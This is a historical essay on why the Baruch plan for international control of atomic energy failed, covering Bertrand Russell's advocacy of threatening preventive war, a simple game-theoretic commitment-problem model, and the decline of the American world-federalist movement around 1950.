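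Documents published by the Wilson Center suggest that the Department of Energy slightly overstates the case when it says that neither side showed the least inclination to change its position during these months. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who was advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked Baruch's plan in the General Assembly on 29 October as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But in early November he proposed, and Stalin approved, a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had its veto, so the offer was a concession on inspection but not on who would have the final say.

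On 5 December Baruch submitted his conclusions and recommendations for the Commission's report to the Security Council. Gromyko's *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946) contains a Russian version of the text, in which Baruch put his demand on the veto more gently. The permanent members would promise not to use it to protect a violator, and the Charter would not change. On 30 December ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet government said it abstained because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb, but Baruch's text banned the production, possession and use of atomic weapons by every party to the treaty. The complaint makes sense only as an objection to when the ban would take effect.

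Baruch and his staff then resigned, and in March 1947 the Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission. A second report followed in September. This time the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland abstained. The new report improved on the first. The Authority would hold materials and plants as a trustee for the member states, the treaty would settle how to share out plants and stockpiles among countries, and inspectors would need a warrant for some searches.

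The members also could not agree on a definition of "destruction". The Soviet side wanted the treaty to require the destruction of all bombs. The American delegate pointed out that a dismantled bomb still leaves its uranium or plutonium, and said the real question was who would control this material. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the material, but would not discuss its control separately from the destruction of the bombs.

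In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. In the Security Council, according to the United Nations record, the Soviet side complained that after almost two years the Commission still had not produced a convention banning atomic weapons. The Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, told the Council that the proposed suspension was meant to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the Commission's three reports. That autumn the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding.

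The Assembly also insisted that the talks continue, and they went on without progress until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, but the Commission had designed its plan for a world in which only one country had bombs to give up.

### Whether penalties without a veto meant anything

Acheson and Lilienthal had opposed the penalties from the start because they thought nobody could enforce them at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly consider the veto probably worthless strategically, since the only real sanction if the agreement broke down would be a threat of war. Whether they are right depends on who violates the agreement.

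A small state could not use the veto, and if it had no powerful ally, no permanent member would have much reason to veto its punishment, so Baruch's clause would make little difference. One of the consultants had imagined such a case, in which the ruler of "Ruritania" seizes a plant and the other members go to war against him with ordinary weapons, bombing the plant first.

The clause could matter a lot if the violator were an ally of a great power. For example, the Soviet Union could not block a lawful decision to punish Poland. It could still threaten to defend Poland, but it would then be openly defying the Security Council, and some governments might hesitate to support the Soviet Union.

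The hardest case would have been a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States. The Council could have voted for punishment, but the states that voted for war would have had to fight it themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe think the punishments might have included an atomic attack. Baruch did not mention one in his speech, and once his system was complete no nation could lawfully have had a bomb. Punishing the Soviet Union would then have meant a land war against the largest army in Europe.

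A vote could still have had some value, because governments that had agreed in advance on what counted as a crime would have found it harder to say they needed more time. But the Americans had another way to get most of this benefit. Article 51 of the Charter already lets states defend themselves and each other against an armed attack without waiting for the Council to approve. In a memorandum of July 1946, Baruch's delegation suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some of the steps that come before an atomic attack. If the other nations had accepted this, they could have lawfully attacked a violator without any vote, and the veto would hardly have mattered. The Soviet government might well have rejected the definition too, but it could not have claimed to be defending the Charter's voting rules.

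The demand also reversed the American position of 1945, when officials had wanted the veto for the United States because they would not let other countries order American forces into a war. On paper, Baruch's clause took away part of that protection, since the United States could not have vetoed a war against a violator that it preferred to leave alone. Senators who heard the plan seem to have welcomed it anyway. The loss must have seemed small, because most members of the United Nations leaned towards the United States, and Wu finds a strong belief in Washington that the most likely violator was the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

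The same clause was dangerous for the Soviet Union. The majority judging its conduct was never likely to be friendly, and one of the five offences was interfering with the Authority's work, so a quarrel over access to a closed town could have given its rivals a lawful reason to go to war. The clause was a poor choice for the centre of the negotiation because it gave the United States little extra protection against its main rival while requiring that rival to give up a great deal.

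Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American official who worked on the negotiations, concluded that the clause let the Soviet government oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". It could defend great-power unity without saying what kind of control it would accept. He thought the Americans missed a chance in 1947, when the Soviet side proposed that the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Nobody pressed the Soviet side to say which cases. Wu blames this on Baruch's stubbornness, although Baruch had resigned by then.

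Dropping the clause would probably not have produced an agreement. Gromyko called the idea of international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the Commission's majority complained that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored the problem of finding secret plants. But the two sides would at least have argued about ownership and inspection, on which the safety of any plan depended.

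### Whether the plan amounted to world government

Baruch's clause made his plan look more like a government than the consultants' plan had. The historian Joseph Baratta asked in 1985 whether the plan was a proposal for world government, and he returned to the subject in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race* (Baratta, 2024). He writes that Oppenheimer told Baruch nobody could prevent war unless international law applied to the citizens of nations, as federal law does to the citizens of states. But Baratta adds that Oppenheimer never supported a world state or wanted to scrap the UN Charter, and thought the Authority could work without immediate UN reform.

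Baruch's delegation raised the question with Acheson in mid-May 1946. Acheson told them there were only two ways to go further than the consultants. One was a treaty in which every nation promised to go to war against a violator, which he thought meant little. The other was a world government, which would treat every war as a civil war, and he did not think that meant a "damned thing". He later explained that a government needs about 95 per cent of its people to accept it and cannot work if 20 per cent refuse, citing Ireland, Palestine and India under British rule.

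Both supporters and opponents of world government backed the American proposals, according to the abstract of *Debate on World Government or Discussion of Atomic Energy Control* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1946).

Some parts of the plan do resemble a federation. The Authority's decisions would guide national atomic agencies, and these would be subordinate to it as far as its work required. Local officials could not stop its inspectors from entering a country. The treaty would punish individuals as well as states, which Emery Reves and the federalists considered the difference between law and a mere agreement between governments. A majority could also decide against a great power, though only in this field.

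But Baruch proposed international control with a few of the legal features of a federation, not a world government. A world government needs a monopoly of legitimate force, and under his plan states would keep their armies. No parliament would represent the world's people.

The answer also depends on the size of the state. For a small country that the other members could easily overpower, the arrangement would have worked much like a government. But a federation is supposed to be able to compel its largest members too, and Baruch's plan was weakest against them.

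Baruch also never settled whether a state could leave. He said that nations sign treaties of their own free will, and Wu observes that a sovereign state may also withdraw from them. But a country that withdrew and took back the plants on its soil would have committed what the treaty called seizure. If the other members treated this as a crime, states would have almost no right to leave, as in the federalists' indivisible republics. If they allowed it, a government planning to build a bomb could avoid the penalties Baruch cared about most by giving notice first.

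## Who gives up power first: Russell and the American monopoly

Baruch and Gromyko had each asked the other side to go first. Their quarrel is an example of the transition problem, the difficulty of moving from rival armed states to a common authority when whoever disarms first is exposed.

The transition problem is separate from the question of whether a world authority would be good. Two governments could agree on every detail of the finished system and still refuse to start, because each would be worse off than before if it disarmed and the process then stopped. A conqueror who disarmed everyone else would have solved the transition problem, but might set up an authority that nobody should want.

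By about 1960 Niebuhr and another American realist, Hans Morgenthau, had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). Neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. In the late 1940s the British philosopher Bertrand Russell had proposed creating one by threatening the Soviet Union with war while only the United States had the bomb.

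### What Russell proposed

Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he was not against all wars. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, Blitz calls him a non-absolute pacifist, someone who thinks war is evil but a few wars are necessary. He supported the war against Hitler and regretted his earlier support for appeasement.

Days after Hiroshima, Russell's *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945) called for an international authority that alone could make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium and have enough soldiers to guard it. Russell then dismissed the idea as Utopian because the United States and the Soviet Union, distrusting each other, would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. Baruch and Gromyko faced the same transition problem ten months later.

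Russell saw another possibility, which he considered less desirable but better than the end of civilisation. The United States could use its temporary superiority to disarm every country that would not enter a close military alliance with it, and "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He expected American respect for international justice to rule this out. On 1 September he wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire, could save the world, but added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

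Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, Russell advocated something fairly close to it. The United States would lead a confederation of nations, and the Soviet Union would have time to consider joining. If it refused, Russell wrote, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds four conditions for a justified war in the article. The target state must have refused to join and be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government must be democratic, and the war must aim at a system in which wars are less likely. If this plan proved too ambitious, Russell suggested, the United States could protect any country that promised not to make atomic bombs. Perkins thinks this suggestion anticipated NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949.

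Over the next four years Russell changed his mind several times about whether the Soviet government would give way:

| When and where | What he recommended | Did he expect the Soviet government to give way? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945, House of Lords | Put the case for international control to Moscow | Yes, if someone put it convincingly |
| December 1947, Royal Empire Society | Invite Russia into an alliance, and go to war if it will not join | Probably |
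| March 1948, *New Leader* | Threaten war | No opinion |
| May 1948, private letter to Walter Marseille | Establish world government, at the price of war | No |
| November 1948, Westminster School | Strengthen the Western alliance | He hoped that Russia would see it could not win |
| September 1949, *New Leader* | Insist on Baruch's plan or an equivalent, "even to the point of war, if necessary" | Possibly, if the West was clearly stronger |

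Russell's letter to Marseille, a psychoanalyst who was also corresponding with Einstein, is the harshest of these texts. Russell expected a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worthwhile." Four months earlier he had published a speech saying that a war fought within a year or two might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. The Communist coup in Czechoslovakia that February may explain why he no longer expected Moscow to yield, but it hardly changed how far the Soviet army could advance.

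In an April 1948 article, Russell listed six ways the rivalry could end and ranked four of them. He put a peaceful partition of the world first, an early war that America won second, a Soviet victory third and an inconclusive war last. He left two unranked as highly improbable, including a Russian return to capitalism. Blitz points out that the two sides coexisted for four decades and that Soviet communism then collapsed, so Russell's first choice came true, followed by an outcome he had hardly considered.

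At Westminster School on 20 November 1948, someone asked Russell what chance Britain had of surviving another war. He answered that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in" there were three alternatives: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. The next day newspapers reported that he wanted a war. Nigel Lawson, a schoolboy in the audience who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered it the same way, though an editor of Russell's letters replied that Lawson had forgotten the "if".

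Russell's last article of this kind appeared on 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and twenty days before Truman announced the test.

### Denials, admissions and the scholars

Russell wrote to *The Observer* the week after the Westminster talk that he had not urged immediate war, but had said only that the democracies should be prepared to use force and make this clear to Russia. Many people did not believe him. According to Andrew Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 that his views on preventive war were incompatible with being its president. The following month, in his Nobel lecture, Russell proposed that anyone caught advocating a preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool of mechanical sharks.

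In 1951 Russell admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might get the Soviet government to accept Baruch's proposal. Two years later he called the claim that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. When John Freeman asked Russell on the BBC in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, he said, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He added that he would have been prepared to go through with it, since "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

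By 1961, in *Has Man a Future?*, Russell was more critical of the Baruch plan, which he had wanted to enforce. He still thought it had great merits and was generous for a country with a nuclear monopoly. But he thought Stalin's government was bound to reject parts of it, because it was suspicious, with some reason, and knew it would nearly always be outvoted. If he was right, he had been ready in the late 1940s to fight a war over the Soviet government's refusal of terms it could not have been expected to accept.

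Russell wrote in his autobiography that he had forgotten suggesting the threat and had thought Russia very likely to yield. The letter to Marseille contradicts this. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from it because he was by then a leader of the peace movement. Blitz thinks he had grown tired of the question and confused about his own record.

The scholars also disagree about what to call Russell's position. Blitz says he never advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat of war meant to prevent one. Similarly, a policeman who warns a suspect about the death penalty may only want a confession. The mathematician John von Neumann, by contrast, reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he wanted to do it today, and the Soviet government could have done nothing to satisfy him.

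Perkins prefers the term "conditional preventive war". In his reply, *Russell and Preventive War*, he objected that Blitz's wording suggested the Soviet Union faced only a threat, when Russell meant the West to attack if the threat failed. Blitz accepted a small rewording in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War* but kept his distinction. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, thinks the distinction almost disappears in the *Cavalcade* article, since the ultimatum demanded that a great power give up its sovereignty.

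Much of this dispute is about words, because all three scholars agree that Russell wanted the West to threaten war over international control. The more substantial disagreement is about whether his expectation that Moscow would yield made him less blameworthy. Lackey's *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996) compares him to a killer who resolves to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress, and who is no less wicked for thinking such dresses are rare. Perkins's *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996) answers that a killer who is 95 per cent certain of meeting one is surely worse than a killer who would have abandoned the plan at those odds. Perkins is right that expectations matter, but Lackey's further point seems stronger. Russell had very little information about how Stalin would respond to an ultimatum, and someone who proposes to risk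 a war ought to find out or admit he does not know.

### The argument and its weak points

Lackey finds a utilitarian argument in the articles, in which Russell judges each policy by its likely consequences. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Without international control of atomic weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union will sooner or later fight a war with them.
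2. A war in which only one side has the bomb would be much less terrible.
3. The Soviet government will not accept international control unless the West threatens it.
4. During its monopoly the United States can impose control, either by the threat or by a quick victory.
5. If every available course is bad, one should choose the one with the least expected harm.

As Lackey presents it, the argument works only if a small war now and a far larger one later are the only options, and the long peace since 1949 is some evidence that they were not. But Russell could have been badly wrong that atomic war was inevitable and still have had a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early war would kill 20 million people and a later one 500 million. The early war would then reduce expected deaths if it removed more than a 4 per cent chance of the later one.

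The argument is much weaker on whether the United States could have won quickly. According to Lackey, the United States had only two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. A 1949 military study, the Harmon report, found that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Soviet army from moving west. The Americans also could not have relied on delivering their bombs. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks an attack in 1948 would have killed great numbers of Russians and been followed by a Soviet occupation of continental Western Europe.

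The size of the stockpile was a closely guarded secret, so Russell could not have known these figures, but he knew he was relying on hearsay. When a member of the Westminster audience asked why he expected a short war, he said that people who knew had told him so.

A victory would also have had to last. Surviving Soviet scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, so the victors would have needed to occupy an enormous country, or at least inspect it for decades. Russell seems to have recognised part of this. He told the Westminster audience that the Western alliance must impose itself on the whole world until the world had been "educated into a unified sanity", and thought re-educating Russia might take thirty years.

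Perkins thinks Russell had good reason to expect a threat to work without a war, because the Soviet Union was devastated, was demobilising and had no bomb. But George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to yield even if yielding was sensible. Blitz regrets that Russell never publicly answered Kennan. Lackey adds that Stalin would have had to believe the threat, which probably required Truman to commit himself publicly and irrevocably to carrying it out. Without that commitment the threat would have been a bluff, but making it would have left Truman little choice but to act if Stalin refused.

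The moral objection remains even if all the practical objections fail. The bombs would have fallen on the people of Moscow and Leningrad, who had just suffered more from Hitler than the British or the Americans had. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill civilians for what their government may do in the future will reject the last step of the argument, whatever the numbers are.

### The commitment problem

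The theory of war includes a more careful version of Russell's reasoning. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, there is nearly always a bargain both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain once it has grown stronger.

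Suppose two rivals divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight a war in the first period, the winner takes the whole prize in both. The leader would win with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.5 in the second, because the rival is catching up. A war in either period reduces the leader's payoff by *a* and the rival's by *b*.

- If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − *a*, or 1.8 − *a*.
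- If it keeps the peace, the most it can get now is the whole prize, worth 1.
- In the second period the rival could expect 0.5 − *b* from fighting, so it will not accept less than that. The leader can therefore get at most 0.5 + *b*.
- The best possible peace is thus worth 1.5 + *b* to the leader.

The leader prefers war to every possible peace when 1.8 − *a* is greater than 1.5 + *b*, that is, when *a* + *b* is less than 0.3. If the two sides' costs total more than 0.3, the leader prefers some peaceful division to war.

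Now suppose each side's cost of war is 0.1. War gives the leader 1.7 and the rival 0.1. Both would do better under an agreement that gave the leader 0.9 in each period, since the leader would get 1.8 and the rival 0.2. But once the rival has caught up, it can expect 0.4 from fighting and has no reason to accept 0.1. The leader foresees that even if it takes everything in the first period, peace will bring it only 1.6, so it attacks. They fight even though neither has misjudged the other, because the rival cannot bind itself to the agreement.

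Russell's ultimatum was meant to prevent this difficulty from arising. If the Soviet Union accepted international control and never built a bomb, its chances would not improve, and the United States would have less reason to attack. But the Soviet Union would then have had to trust a stronger country indefinitely, and the Americans' promise to give up their own bombs had the same weakness as the rival's promise in the example. A strong international authority could enforce both promises, but the two sides would first have to create it, which is the transition problem again. In 1946 the consultants and Baruch proposed stages to keep each step small, but the Americans' last step was not small.

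### Four years without an attack

The American monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 to 29 August 1949, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during that time. According to Perkins, the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise atomic attacks, with code names such as Broiler and Trojan. Having these plans does not mean the government had decided to use them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used this history to consider whether the first developer of a very powerful AI would exploit its lead.

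One explanation for American restraint is that the advantage was too small. In the example, with the other numbers unchanged, a leader whose chance of winning now is below 0.75 does not gain by attacking, even if war does no damage. The United States, with thirteen bombs and unreliable bombers, may well have been below that threshold if winning meant settling the matter for good. War would also probably have meant the loss of Western Europe, a third party that the example leaves out.

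The example also assumes that the leader knows when it will be overtaken. An official who believed Groves's estimate of twenty years had no reason to hurry. Bush and Conant, who expected three or four years, had more reason to worry, but they argued for international control rather than an attack.

Perhaps the most important simplification is that war has the same cost in both periods. Once both sides have many nuclear weapons, a war would do each far more damage. If the cost to each rises to 0.4 in the second period, either side would accept as little as 0.1 rather than fight, so the leader's peacetime share could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Losing the lead might be a disaster or hardly matter, depending on how well each side bargains. This is close to Brodie's view that mutual fear could keep the peace, and it weakens the case for attacking early.

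None of these considerations includes a leader's moral reluctance to attack, which Russell had expected to restrain Washington. There is some evidence that such reluctance did matter. In April 1950 American officials rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a secret policy paper that Blitz quotes. They wrote that "the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be morally corrosive", and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. But the paper dates from after the Soviet test and also gives practical reasons, so it cannot show that conscience alone would have prevented an attack in 1948. One practical reason was that a satisfactory international order would be difficult to create after such a war, and Russell had wanted the war in order to create one.

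## Why the proposals failed

By the end of 1946 the official plan for international control was stuck because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. United World Federalists (UWF) was founded two months later and had its best year in 1949, when diplomats had almost stopped discussing atomic control. The failures of the plan and the movement therefore need separate explanations, although they share some causes.

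One way to check a proposed cause is to imagine the late 1940s without it and ask whether the proposals would still have failed. The answers are guesses, but they help separate the causes that mattered from those that were merely present.

### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

The simplest explanation of the plan's failure is that Stalin had already decided to build his own bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. A government that was secretly looking for uranium and building reactors could hardly let in foreign geologists whose job was to find them.

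Some of the best evidence comes from Stalin's personal files. The historian David Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, presented a set of cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov suggested that the Soviets offer inspection, explaining that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out control. Stalin commented only that atomic inspection should be kept separate from inspection of general arms reductions, because the first should be permanent and the second temporary. In December he accepted an American draft on arms reductions as a basis for talks, told Molotov which wording to insist on, and advised against additions that he expected to fail.

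Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and needed a Soviet alternative that sounded coherent. These cables could also have come from a government moving towards a compromise, but the timing supports Holloway, since Molotov suggested inspection in response to bad publicity. Holloway's account of the cables gives no sign that Stalin or Molotov considered slowing the Soviet programme.

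Forty years later, in a remark Holloway quotes, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on having a bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had defended the policy at the time and had a reason to spread the blame, as his second remark does, but both remarks fit what the two governments did.

A milder Soviet government might have admitted more inspectors, but it probably would not have gone without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. But countries with very different leaders also built bombs. Britain, an American ally with an elected government, decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964, so all the permanent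 members of the Security Council ended up with the bomb.

### American terms and American doubts

Under Baruch's plan the United States would have given up its bombs last. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic science had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Wallace thought Washington was asking the Soviets to reveal this information before it decided whether to continue. Truman dismissed him in September, after Wallace criticised American policy towards Russia in a speech.

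Many of the Americans responsible for the plan did not expect it to succeed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had by mid-1946, roughly when Baruch made his speech, and from then on negotiated for propaganda. Baruch's team thought they had already offered as much as was safe. They preferred no agreement to a worse one, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By 1947 even Oppenheimer had given up and asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks.

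Some officials supported international control for reasons that had little to do with the bomb. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up the committee that led to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. Others wanted to be seen responding to a frightened public, and planned to blame the Soviet Union if the talks broke down. Officials with these motives could bring a radical plan to the United Nations, but they had little reason to make concessions to get it adopted.

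The United States could have made a better offer by promising to stop making bombs on the day the first geologists entered the Soviet Union. It would have given up fairly little by stopping in 1946, when it had fewer than a dozen. Nobody made this offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that it would have been enough, because of a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described. Inspectors who see enough to reassure one side may also see enough to help it attack the other. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given American bomber crews the list of targets they badly lacked.

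Even with Soviet agreement, a treaty would have been hard to get through the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries. Better American terms would therefore probably not have produced a treaty, though they would have shown more clearly whether the Soviet government would accept any real control.

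### Secrecy and confusion

American officials made these decisions with very poor information, much of which General Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, controlled. In January 1946 a committee of military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would have 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about seven at the end of that year. When David Lilienthal told Truman in 1947 how few bombs there were, the president was visibly shocked.

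Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb also relied on a secret. The United States and Britain had been quietly buying up uranium, and Groves claimed in December 1945 that their joint trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. He believed the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not process it quickly. Most people could not question this reasoning because he would not reveal the trust's work. Secrecy rules also prevented scientists who disagreed, including Vannevar Bush and James Conant, from arguing their case freely during the war.

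An outsider could have made a simpler estimate. Carl Shulman pointed out to Zaidi and Dafoe that repeating the Manhattan Project would have cost about 7 per cent of the Soviet Union's 1946 economic output, spread over several years. This was a heavy burden for a ruined country, but a dictator who wanted a bomb badly could impose it.

Groves also made a serious mistake in the other direction. He supported the August 1945 publication of the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the project, partly to mark out what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

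Nobody was clearly in charge of policy either. In November 1945 Bush wrote that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Two months earlier, Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had proposed an agreement with the Soviet Union so unclearly that some of the cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. During 1946 many of the scientists who supported international control spent most of their energy fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, this left them little time to examine the American plan critically.

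Better information might have made officials take the talks more seriously, since a nuclear monopoly is worth less if it will end in three years rather than twenty. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress might instead have become a reason for war. Secrecy clearly made American policy worse, but it is much less clear that openness would have produced an agreement.

### Many sufficient causes and a single case

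Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined. This means that several causes were each enough to bring it about, so removing any one of them would have left the result unchanged. In their view, better policymaking would probably not have been enough either. They can imagine success only in a very different world, in which at least one of these things was true:

- The Soviet Union accepted a junior place beside the United States.
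- The two countries had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They were equally strong in both ordinary and atomic weapons.
- Their leaders worried much more about an arms race, or looked much further ahead.
- The United States stopped the Soviet programme by force.

They also warn that this was a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn mainly from how people formed beliefs and responded to news, and less from how the story ended. They add that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

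The warning is also a reason for caution about the word "overdetermined". After a negotiation fails, every obstacle looks large enough to have stopped it. If France and West Germany had failed to agree on coal and steel in 1951, historians could easily have blamed three wars in seventy years, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

Still, some of the obstacles would have faced almost any negotiators. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, and neither could be safe at every stage of an exchange. The claim that failure was overdetermined seems strongest for these obstacles and weakest for personal causes, such as Baruch's vanity or Stimson's vagueness.

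### What Americans told the pollsters

Public opinion affected both the plan and the movement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, domestic pressure led Truman to commit the United States to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

Almost everyone knew about the danger. Eberhart (2020), an article first printed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947, reported surveys in which 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb by August 1946. Some of them had never heard of the United Nations, which was supposed to control the bomb.

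Americans gave very different answers depending on what pollsters asked. In the table, quotation marks show the wording where it survives in these accounts.

| Date | What the pollsters asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries | About 70% against | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| September 1945 | Whether the United States could keep the secret for long | 90% thought not | Zaidi and Dafoe |
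| October 1945 | International control through the Security Council | 17% for | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | Whether the powers should agree that atomic bombs "should never be used as a war weapon" | 67% for | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1946 (Gallup) | Joining other nations in abolishing national forces, with an international police force to keep the peace | 52% for, 24% against, 22% undecided | Yoder |
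| 1947 (Gallup) | Whether "the UN should be strengthened to make it a world government" | 56% for | Daley |
| 1948 (Roper) | Whether the United States should take the first step in turning the UN into a federation | 63% for | Yoder |

The two results from October 1945 differ by 50 points. A promise never to use the bomb would have required no visible sacrifice from Americans, while international control meant sharing power over it with other governments. Most people wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, even though nearly everyone thought it would soon get out.

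The polls on world government have a related weakness. By 1948 the federalists could claim a growing majority, but agreeing with a pollster took no effort, and the questions did not mention higher taxes, Soviet votes in a world parliament or foreign inspectors in Tennessee. People could also support a world government while expecting another war. In a Gallup poll about a year after Japan's defeat, 65 per cent thought the United States would be in another war within 25 years. The website Old Magazine Articles quotes the poll from a magazine of the time.

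Politicians also voiced support that committed them to little. In 1946 a questionnaire asked candidates for Congress about turning the United Nations into a federation that could make law by majority vote. Yoder reports that 53 of the 65 who answered approved, but hundreds of candidates were running that year, and those who disliked the idea may not have bothered to reply.

Firmer public support would hardly have changed Stalin's mind, since American voters had no influence on him. But it could have mattered a great deal to the federalists, whose only source of power was persuading American voters.

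### A divided movement

The federalists never agreed on who should join a world government, what powers it should have or how to create it. In Congress, some of their natural allies supported a world federation while others supported an Atlantic union, so a cautious member could praise the general idea without voting for either.

The divisions also affected the movement's finances. According to *The Politics of World Federation*, the only substantial sum the movement ever received was a million dollars from Anita McCormick Blaine, heiress to a harvesting-machine fortune. It funded the Foundation for World Government, run by Stringfellow Barr, a former college president. UWF, which did most of the lobbying, could have paid for nearly two more expansion campaigns like that of 1948 with the same money. In June 1951 the student members left UWF, partly because they wanted a larger share of its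 funds.

A united movement would probably have won more votes in Congress, but it would still have faced major legal obstacles at home. UWF wanted a constitutional amendment allowing the United States to join a world federation, and tried to start the process through the states. By March 1950, six states had passed a resolution supporting the idea, according to The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill*. For the states to force a constitutional convention, 32 of the 48 had to apply, and 36 then had to ratify the amendment. Even if the amendment had been ratified, the Soviet Union would still have had to join the federation.

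### Korea and the charge of disloyalty

North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 quickly ended one part of the movement, forcing Henry Usborne to abandon the people's convention he had planned to hold in Geneva that December. American soldiers were now fighting a communist army that the Soviet Union had armed, so it became much harder to recommend sharing a government with the Soviets.

But the attack on the American federalists had begun before the war. In February 1950, witnesses from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the Society of the War of 1812 and several women's patriotic societies told a Senate subcommittee that UWF was subversive. That month Senator Joseph McCarthy made his famous speech about communists in the State Department. Also in 1950, Joseph Kamp published *We Must Abolish These United States*, which listed members of Congress who had supported federalist proposals.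 Alan Cranston, UWF's president, had to deny that his organisation "stinks of Communist Government" and said that it barred communists from membership. Moscow radio meanwhile called his predecessor, Cord Meyer, the fig leaf of American imperialism.

State legislatures that had endorsed world federation began to withdraw their support. Virginia's senators decided that world government "would entail the surrender of national sovereignty", which federalists had openly acknowledged. Maryland State Archives' *House Joint Resolution 4* (1951) proposed to repeal the state's resolutions of 1943 and 1949 and reverse its position, on the grounds that efforts were under way to merge American sovereignty into an international federation. A milder preamble, apparently an amendment, appears in Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1951* (1951) and mentions only "conflicting opinions" about where Maryland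 stood.

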